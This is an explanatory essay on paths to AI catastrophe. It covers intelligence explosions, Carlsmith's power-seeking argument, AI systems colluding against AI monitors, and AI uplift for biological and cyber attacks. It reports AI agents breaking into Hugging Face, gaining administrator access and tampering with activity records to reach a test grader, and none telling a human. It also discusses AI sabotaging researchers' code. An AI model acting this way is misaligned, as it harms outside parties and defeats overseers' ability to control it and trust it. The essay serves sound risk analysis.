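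Influence over successors is different because it depends on AI doing the research, at any speed. A misaligned system that writes training code could insert changes that pass its own goals to the next model. It could do this at a company where AI does all the work but progress is no faster than today. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so part of this opportunity exists now, although people still supervise the work. Influencing successors therefore requires self-improvement, at least in a weak sense, but not an explosion.

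### One link in a chain

A fault tree is a diagram of the events that could combine to cause a failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry, which used it to work out how a whole system might fail. Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that seizes control from humanity. In their tree, a catastrophe happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

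1. Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so the resulting superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Because every condition has to hold, the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions are met. Baum and colleagues assign values to three of them based on their reading of Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments, and set the other three to 1 for convenience.

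| | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Baum and colleagues say they made the estimates with little effort and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. But the arithmetic shows how doubts about self-improvement affect the argument. If the chance that anyone builds an AI that can start the process is only one in ten, the totals fall to about 5% and 1%.

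That reduction applies only to catastrophes that come through self-improvement, because the tree includes no others. If there is also a 5% chance of catastrophe by some unrelated route, cutting the risk from self-improvement from 51% to 5% lowers the combined risk from about 53% to about 10%. Eliminating the risk from self-improvement would still leave the 5% risk from the other route.

Barrett and Baum's tree doesn't require an explosion either. It includes both a "hard" takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, and a "soft" one, which is slow enough for them to intervene substantially. During a soft takeoff, people might be able to train the system towards better goals as it develops. The model requires self-improvement, and the speed of that improvement affects how likely people are to fail at containing the AI and at giving it safe goals.

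These two tasks can also conflict. Isolating an AI from the outside world makes escape harder but may also prevent the AI from learning what people value. Baum and colleagues note that Bostrom has favoured strict isolation, while Goertzel expects an AI to turn out better with plenty of human contact.

The tree also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future is not catastrophic in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki use a broader definition, under which a permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if the superintelligence treats people well. Safe goals would then prevent a catastrophe only if they included leaving people in charge.

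### Three dangers of an explosion

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous, none of which requires a single AI to take over the world.

An intelligence explosion could make capabilities grow faster than society can adapt. In computer security, AI might speed up defence as much as attack, but defence is harder in biology. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus would then spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Models that could help someone make a biological weapon might also arrive before good safeguards against misuse. Slower progress could eventually bring the same threats, but it would leave more time to prepare.

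People could also lose oversight of AI. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. They could use AI to supervise AI, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A misaligned system might then corrupt its successors, or escape and keep running on computers that its developers don't control. Chan and colleagues think this could result in human extinction. This danger is the closest to the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument.

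Finally, an explosion could weaken the checks that stop any one group from gaining too much power. States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. An explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence key decision-makers. In the longer run, automation could remove an old obstacle to dictatorship, the ruler's need for many people's cooperation.

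If a small group used the lead that an explosion creates to take permanent control, the result could be an existential catastrophe in which most people survive. This danger doesn't require misaligned AI, because the systems could do exactly what their users want. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are then irrelevant, but the lead matters even more.

### An explosion without a catastrophe

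An explosion isn't sufficient for catastrophe either. Developers might align the first systems, which could then help to align the next ones. Chan and colleagues think that AI could speed up safety research as well as other research, and that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. But alignment would have to last through many generations of systems. If each new system has a 99% chance of keeping the good goals of the one before, and nobody repairs the failures, the chance that those goals survive 50 generations is only about 60%. Alignment with users' wishes also wouldn't stop those users from seizing power.

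Progress could also level off early. An explosion that stopped at the level of the best human experts would not produce the superintelligence in the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument. It could still be dangerous, since a company might be able to run a million copies of an expert hacker. AI might also become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

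The physical world would slow even a general superintelligence, because new technology requires experiments and specialised materials require supply chains that take time to build. An AI might design a new weapon in an afternoon and then wait months for the equipment to make it. Chan and colleagues suggest that in the meantime, AI capabilities could spread to others and help preserve the balance of power. These delays offer less protection against attacks that use what already exists, such as computer networks, known diseases and people who are open to persuasion.

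### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

The Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument may also give an AI reasons not to start an explosion. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable successor could threaten the AI that built it, just as a superintelligence could threaten people. He uses "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a system with goals would act.

Suppose a company trains an AI to make paper clips, and the AI comes to value bending metal into the right shape. The AI then trains a better successor, which discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The company gets more paper clips. But by the first AI's values, the successor is wasting the metal, and it may also destroy the first AI to stop it from interfering, so the first AI would have done better not to build it.

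In this example, both systems have learned a goal that correlated with success in training but isn't the one their designers intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value collecting keys at least as much as opening chests.

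An AI could not easily copy such a goal into its successor. Learned goals are spread across billions of numbers inside a model, and an AI would have to decipher the goals before it could reproduce them. Modifying itself instead of building a successor would not solve the problem, because the modified version might also have different goals.

Salib then considers the order in which an AI would gain three abilities. He thinks recognising the danger of self-improvement is the easiest, since most people can understand it. Improving AI is harder, because only a few people can advance the state of the art, and aligning a more capable system is the hardest, because nobody has managed it. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would hold back until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts a plateau at about human level, "at least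 if AIs have their way", which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

An AI seems more dangerous if it learns alignment before it learns to improve itself, because it could then improve itself without hesitation. Salib points out that this order is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon too.

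Some improvements, such as running on faster chips or making temporary copies of itself, would put an AI's goals at much less risk. Salib replies that an AI would struggle to build a chip factory unnoticed. Copies could become rivals if each cared only about its own output, such as metal it had bent itself, but this seems less of a problem if they delete themselves when a job is done. An AI might also accept riskier improvements if it expected its developers to replace it soon anyway, since it would have little to lose.

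The most important reply is that developers will improve AI themselves. They can train a new model regardless of what the old one prefers, and they already use AI in the research. Recursive self-improvement therefore doesn't depend on an AI deciding to improve itself. Salib accepts that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level. He suggests that AI systems might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developers is already out of their control, so this possibility offers little reassurance.

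Salib says that an existential catastrophe could happen even if AI held back from improving itself, because people might build a dangerous superintelligence without AI's help. He also thinks that AI well short of superintelligence could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic, either by acting on its own or by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. He concludes that if self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, regulators should put more effort into these other dangers.

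## Takeover by AI without an explosion

Misaligned AI could take control from people even if AI research never sped up. Human researchers might build the dangerous systems at an ordinary pace, and companies might deploy them because they are useful. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes a detailed argument of this kind and assigns a probability to each step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

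The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They don't have to be superintelligent, and he thinks even specialised ones could be very dangerous.

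Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all of them hold.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
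| Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith still assigns the third premise a probability of only 40%, because a system can be safe to use without having ideal goals. He compares it to hiring a contractor who cares only about his own income. The arrangement works because the client pays him for the job and keeps him away from the company's bank account, but it works less well if he is an excellent hacker.

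The fifth premise requires a huge escalation, from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith thinks people would more likely than not stop the process before it got that far.

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and found that low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. The first two premises look much more likely to be true in late 2026 than they did in 2021, since companies now run AI agents that carry out long plans and are very good at hacking. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the original 5% to about 10%.

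None of Carlsmith's premises is about self-improvement. He lists several things that people often assume the danger requires, including very fast progress, one actor far ahead of the rest, an intelligence explosion and a system that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks that each could make matters worse but that serious risks can arise without any of them.

Carlsmith's 5% probability of catastrophe includes scenarios with recursive self-improvement. His 65% for the first premise covers every way of arriving at APS systems by 2070, including research that AI carries out. He also names increasingly automated AI research as one reason people might fail to correct problems in time. Estimating the risk without self-improvement would require reassessing every premise with that possibility removed, and the probabilities of at least the first and fifth would probably be lower. Carlsmith's argument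 therefore shows that a takeover doesn't logically depend on an explosion, but it leaves open how much of the risk would remain without one.

### Superintelligence by ordinary research

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) writes that she thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but would expect general AI to be an existential risk even if she knew that an explosion was impossible. She is responding to critics who dismiss the danger of AI because an explosion sounds like science fiction. Companies and governments have strong reasons to keep improving AI, and she sees no particular reason to think that human intelligence is the limit. A machine can have more memory and computing power than a brain, and run faster.

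Most objections to runaway growth are weak objections to a takeover without an explosion. If ideas get harder to find and chips are scarce, superintelligence takes longer, but it still arrives unless progress stops below that level. If human researchers produced a steady one generation of machines a year, the 49 generations in Chalmers's example would bring a hundredfold increase in intelligence in about half a century. The researchers would probably need growing budgets to keep up even this pace.

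A superintelligence that took fifty years to build could be as capable as one that took a week. But it would probably have rivals almost as capable, and people would have had decades of experience with its predecessors. Humans would also probably not keep doing the research themselves for that long, so the slow route works better as a counterexample to the claim that catastrophe requires recursive self-improvement than as a forecast.

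Krakovna's other reasons mostly concern why an AI might behave badly. In one experiment, a program that improved circuits by trial and selection was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but it produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. The program did not improve itself and had hardly any intelligence. Krakovna adds that an AI could understand human values perfectly without adopting them. People, for example, understand that evolution shaped them to survive and reproduce, but they still eat too much sugar. These are good reasons to expect unintended behaviour, but they don't show that an AI could defeat people who tried to stop it.

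AlexMennen (2017) addresses that question more directly in a LessWrong post, *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*. An AI can start an explosion once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, and it gains a decisive strategic advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at getting what it wants. It could gain that advantage before it is able to start an explosion. An AI that was mediocre at AI research might find a weakness in society that no person had thought of, or be so good at another kind of engineering that it could build machines people couldn't compete with. An AI might also be able to start an explosion but hold back because its successor might not share its goals, which is the reason Salib gives.

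AlexMennen supported the idea that AI might gain world-beating abilities before it can do useful AI research. AI could not yet program AI well, so the task might be especially hard for machines. That was reasonable in 2017, but programming is now one of the things AI does best, and AI writes most of the code at Anthropic. This order of events is therefore less likely, though still possible because AI has also quickly become better at hacking.

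He concedes that an AI that hadn't been through an explosion would have a smaller lead over people, so its takeover attempt would be more likely to fail, and containing it would be more worthwhile. After a reader's comment, he added that the slower route would probably involve many AI systems instead of one. This could make a takeover harder, since the systems might compete, but it suggests how AI could succeed without being brilliant.

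### What numbers can do

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the world, though no single person or institution rules it. People could lose power to a large population of AI systems in the same way, even if those systems competed with one another and none was in charge.

Such a population would have several advantages besides intelligence. Finding and training ten thousand expert hackers takes a government years, but a company that has trained one expert-level system can run ten thousand copies as soon as it has the chips. The copies can work without rest, run faster than people think and share information more easily than human colleagues do. Many would also already be working inside important organisations. Businesses give the AI agents they use accounts, money and access to their systems, so the agents would have less to break into. Sienicki and Sienicki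 make a similar point when they separate cognitive ability from autonomy, resources, authority and coordination. A system of limited ability can have large effects if it is widely used or fills a critical role.

But defenders can also use many fast AI systems. Ten thousand AI hackers are much less dangerous if a million equally good systems are protecting the computers they attack. A large population of AIs can pose the same threat as one superintelligence only if a large part of it turns against people, or at least stops helping them, at about the same time.

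Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, described many systems failing together in *What failure looks like* (2019), which Carlsmith cites. The researcher Carl Shulman explains one way this could happen in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Some safety plans rely on one AI to police another. If all the AIs would prefer a takeover and find a chance to act together, no loyal AI is left to stop them.

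The likelihood that AI systems would join a takeover together depends on how much they have in common. For example, ten AI systems might watch one another, each with a 10% chance of being willing to join a takeover. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are willing is one in ten billion. If the ten are copies of one model and behave alike, it is 10%. For systems from different companies, the probability would fall somewhere in between, because their developers use similar methods. Nobody knows where, though this greatly affects how much protection additional systems provide.

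AI systems can also fail together without coordinating. Sienicki and Sienicki note that shared models, data or instructions can produce the same error in many places, and that dependencies between institutions can spread the damage even if no AI directs it. Such a failure could be very destructive, but it differs from a takeover because nothing is trying to keep people from regaining control.

### Would people use the extra time?

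Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but thinks they have to overcome three problems that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument avoids. One is that slower progress gives rivals time to compete, which makes a single dominant AI less likely. It also gives people time to learn and react.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't need a single dominant AI, so competition between AI systems is not enough to answer it. People's chance to learn and react is more important. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give "warning shots", such as lying or breaking out of a test environment, while people can still control them. Gradual progress should allow more time to act on these warnings.

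He gives several reasons why people might still fail. They may notice a problem without solving it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. As systems become more capable, they get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so fewer warnings could mean either that the systems are safer or that they are better at concealment. Even if most developers understood the danger, the least cautious might carry on, putting pressure on the others to do the same.

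Climate change is his example of a warning that was not enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. He also notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A frightening AI failure could similarly lead to new laws, product recalls or even an international ban.

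Krakovna doubts that governments and universities could keep up with an AI that reached or passed human level over months or even years. This doubt is plausible, but much less persuasive if progress takes decades. Extra time should therefore reduce the risk substantially, perhaps more than any other feature of a world without an explosion, but a takeover would still be possible.

Thorstad also argues that more distant threats are less urgent, because safety work on today's systems may be useless for future AI and later generations will probably be richer and better informed. This is a reasonable argument about when to spend money on the problem, but it has no bearing on whether AI could take over. It also assumes that slow progress puts the danger far away. Even without an explosion, dangerous AI could arrive soon if present systems are already close to it. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 35% chance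 that nobody would be able to build APS systems affordably by 2070. Systems of that kind are already appearing in 2026, so the objection that the threat is distant is now much weaker.

### The nuclear comparison

Thorstad's remaining problem is the hardest to answer. Without an explosion, AI may lack the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom attributes to superintelligence, and Thorstad doubts that the more ordinary abilities in Carlsmith's argument would be enough. If even all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe, an AI that steals money and manipulates voters would have to do more damage than those weapons could.

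One reply is that an AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, could keep disrupting survivors' efforts to rebuild after a successful attack. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up.

A takeover also doesn't have to kill many people. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about permanent disempowerment, and an AI might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling services people want. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to takeover because they can destroy a city without giving anyone control of what is left. The comparison with nuclear weapons is most useful for arguing against claims that moderately capable AI could cause human extinction.

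Both replies depend on the AI being able to keep its power. AI systems need electricity, working data centres and a supply of new chips, all of which people currently provide. An AI that wrecked the economy would endanger its own supplies. If it instead relied on human workers to keep the economy running, they could strike or sabotage the machines. Carlsmith recognises this difficulty. He thinks an AI's prospects would depend on how many factories, laboratories and weapons are automated, and on whether it could get enough people to help by paying, persuading or threatening them. He also points out that an AI could outperform the best individual without outperforming the best organisations, especially if they have aligned AI of their own.

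A takeover by moderately capable AI would probably require widespread misalignment, an economy that can run largely without people, and a failure to respond to earlier warnings. All three conditions could occur together. But Thorstad is right that Carlsmith doesn't show in detail how AI systems would get from serious damage to permanent control.

Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 analysis leaves the same gap. They answer the objection that "superintelligence is required" by pointing to specialised abilities, wide deployment, and institutions that depend on AI, but concede that these don't amount to a route to existential catastrophe. Anyone arguing that moderately capable systems could cause extinction would have to explain why people in very different places and conditions would all fail to survive or adapt. For permanent disempowerment, they would have to explain why people could never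 take back the authority they had lost.

The objection is much weaker if ordinary research eventually produces superintelligence. Such a system could have the abilities that Thorstad finds missing from Carlsmith's argument, however long it took to build. For instance, it could design robots to maintain its data centres and eventually stop depending on human workers.

Someone who accepts Thorstad's objection can assign a lower probability to Carlsmith's fifth premise. Cutting that probability from 40% to 4% reduces the risk of existential catastrophe from 5% to about 0.5%, but doesn't change the 14% chance of a trillion dollars of damage.

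### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in, and MINT Research's *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face* summarises their findings and OpenAI's own account. The 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

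The agents were trying to complete their tasks, not to gain power for its own sake. They couldn't complete these tasks in the intended way, and nearly all the tasks they discussed came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They found a shortcut to the answers but concluded that the program grading the test would disqualify them for using it. When METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 appeared to be seeking information about the grader. The agents' attempts to tamper with records of their own activity also seem to have been aimed at the grader, not at people.

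In fact, OpenAI had no such check. The agents would have received full marks for submitting the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

This is an example of a harmless goal leading to harmful behaviour. Scoring highly on a test is a narrow aim, but information about the grader and control over it would help to achieve it. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the agents also gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that was running the evaluation. MINT Research reports that they knew the attack went beyond their instructions, and that at most six agents considered telling a human about it but none did.

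The coordination was impressive but uneven. One agent became the main organiser and handed out about a tenth of the assignments. Some agents accepted tasks that would ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. Agents also duplicated work and came into conflict. One refused to join the attack, and another stopped a plan to deceive a real person. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board at the time took part, and even with so many agents, no group formed that kept the others in check. That is evidence for correlated failure, at least among agents from one company on the same test.

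The incident also shows how people can fail to use protections they already have. OpenAI said its system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running on these tests. Detection didn't stop most of the agents either. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably shut down the main coordinators, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents a day later.

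This was still far from a takeover. The agents had no plan to keep running after the test and no interest in controlling anything unrelated to it. They misunderstood how the test worked and lost most of their organisers at once without resisting. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra called the incident far larger and more complex than any earlier documented case of misalignment. The incident makes Carlsmith's premises about unintended power-seeking more credible but gives little support to the claim that such systems could defeat humanity.

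METR's findings also have limits. The investigators used an AI model to help read the enormous number of records, and the model left out evidence and made errors. Some of the main findings emerged only on their last visit, after OpenAI supplied more data.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Christiano said in a Toronto lecture on 9 November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover.

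If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, Paul Christiano would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He hopes the real figure is much lower, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic government action. He stresses that such numbers are subjective opinions. According to Infobae, in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he described the one-year risk as closer to 10% than to 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the podcast in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

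Christiano's explanation of why AI would attempt a takeover doesn't depend on an explosion. As Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) describes it, training rewards models for high scores, so they may learn to look for loopholes instead of doing what people intended. Penalties for cheating can teach them to cheat less visibly. Eventually, a system may treat the rules, and the people who enforce them, as obstacles. The introduction to Christiano's lectures says he thinks the Hugging Face incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt, and mainly lacked an ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

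People disagree about whether a more capable system would take those further steps. Christiano thinks humanity might struggle to recover from a similar incident with a much more advanced model. Mowshowitz agrees, but suspects many people don't, and lists ways such an incident could end less badly. For example, the AI might get its reward and not try to control anything else, or people might notice in time to undo the damage.

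His reasons for thinking that AI could win soon depend much more on the pace of progress. For the next 6 to 12 months, his main worry is that AI will increasingly automate AI research and cause a rapid explosion. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development. In September he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at 50%, and by November he had raised it to about two-thirds, although Infobae reports that he has low confidence in the data. He raised it partly because of AI's sudden progress in mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning could see similar gains, though it is messier and more dependent on computing power.

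Most of the argument for that one-year warning depends on an explosion. Today's agents can attack a company, but Christiano gives no reason to think that slightly better ones could overpower a government.

Extrapolating from progress since 2018, he also expects that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. According to BetaKit, he sees no evidence that progress will slow within that time. These systems would be superintelligent, so Thorstad's doubts about the power of weaker AI would not apply to them. But four years is slightly too late for the takeover within three years that he warns of. If the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic continued and applied to AI in general, the same progress would take about two years. That would be fast enough for his warning to come true without an explosion, although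 AI's help with research would probably account for much of the extra speed.

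## People using AI for mass harm

An AI system can contribute to a catastrophe without any aims of its own. If someone wants to kill millions of people or take over a country, AI only has to supply some of the ability they lack. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. They killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023). The cult had a motive for killing everyone but was far from able to do it.

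### Motive, ability and damage

The harm to expect from such people in a year is roughly the product of four quantities:

expected harm = people with the motive × share able to act × chance of success × damage

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with the motive | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share able to make a serious attempt in a given year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
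| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per success | 1 million | 1 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Without AI, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, so there is about a 1% chance that at least one of the thousand succeeds. AI then gives ten times as many of them the ability to try, and the yearly chance rises to about 10%. The chance of at least one success over a decade rises from about 10% to about 63%.

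This calculation doesn't depend on whether the AI has general intelligence or how it was developed. A narrow model limited to biology would add as much risk as a superintelligence if both raised the same factor by the same amount. Recursive self-improvement might produce a more helpful model sooner, but human-led research could produce one too.

Because the factors multiply, modest help from AI at several stages can produce a large increase in expected harm. If AI doubles the share of people able to act, their chance of success and the damage they do, expected harm becomes eight times as large. Defences reduce harm in the same way, so better vaccines that cut the deaths from each attack by nine-tenths would cancel out a tenfold uplift from AI. The effect of AI on a particular kind of attack therefore depends on which factor holds attackers back now and whether AI changes it.

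### Trials of AI help in biology

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was better than 94% of virologists at answering troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026) notes that it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the process. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with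 five in the internet group (6.6%).

AI may still have helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds because so few people finished the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

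The effect was much larger when the work took place entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, worked under only one of these conditions. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

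Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices using them, which suggests that people with more practice at using AI could get more out of it. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

One explanation for the difference between the two trials is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the group without it became more convinced that it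 would have helped them.

But wrong advice from the models also explains part of the result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They found that on one task, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so a lack of practical skill stopped fewer people than the original figures suggest. The 29 may already have been more able than the rest, which would make 41% too high for the group as a whole. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

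Practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They therefore argue that society should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection.

Getting materials and equipment is a separate obstacle that none of these results measures. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and everything else they needed. They also broke the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention, and then get every stage to work in sequence. But an attacker could also take much longer than eight weeks.

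In 2026, the AI company Reflection compared how well two models, Beam and Kimi K3, helped novices write plans for an attack. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial was small, with one extreme result and no statistically significant finding, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so it cannot show that the models are harmless.

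In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts whose talent is the main limit on developing new ones.

### From uplift to risk

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to make one. They cite an estimate of 30,000 such people and expect AI to increase the number, and therefore the risk, by orders of magnitude.

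The risk may not grow that quickly. People who can act only with AI's help would probably succeed less often than trained experts, and the number who want to cause a pandemic might be very small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The total risk would double, for example, if a quarter of it now comes from people whom AI would help, and that quarter grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same.

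The trials focus on novices, but the most dangerous users might be people who already have scientific training. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked working scientists from using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company described five cases but could not say that any of the scientists intended harm. The same knowledge can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, so even Anthropic, which can read the conversations, has difficulty telling who intends harm.

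AI could make both the least and the most skilled attackers more capable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* considers AI agents that operate specialised biology models on a user's behalf. These agents could let novices use the models and let experts generate and test far more designs.

An attacker could cause a global catastrophe by releasing a known disease, because it would spread without further help. Hendrycks and colleagues note that omicron, a variant of COVID-19, reached about half of Europeans and one in four Americans within 100 days of its discovery. But humanity recovered from the Black Death, which they say killed 200 million people, equivalent to four billion today. A pandemic would have to be much worse than any in history to permanently end humanity's prospects. Causing one would probably require a new pathogen, and therefore expert ability.

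Hendrycks and colleagues think engineered pandemics could be an existential threat, since people could design them to be more lethal or contagious than natural ones. An attacker would still have to reach isolated communities and overcome quarantines, vaccines and natural variation in resistance. So AI that helps novices could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe at worst, while an existential catastrophe requires AI that greatly extends what experts can do. Such AI could be narrow, and people could build it without automating AI research, although automated research might produce it sooner.

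### Cyber attacks

AI can help both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker might use. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities, but if AI doubles the number recorded and the share stays the same, they will exploit twice as many. But defenders who find a flaw first can fix it before anyone uses it. A rise in recorded vulnerabilities would therefore be weak evidence of whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

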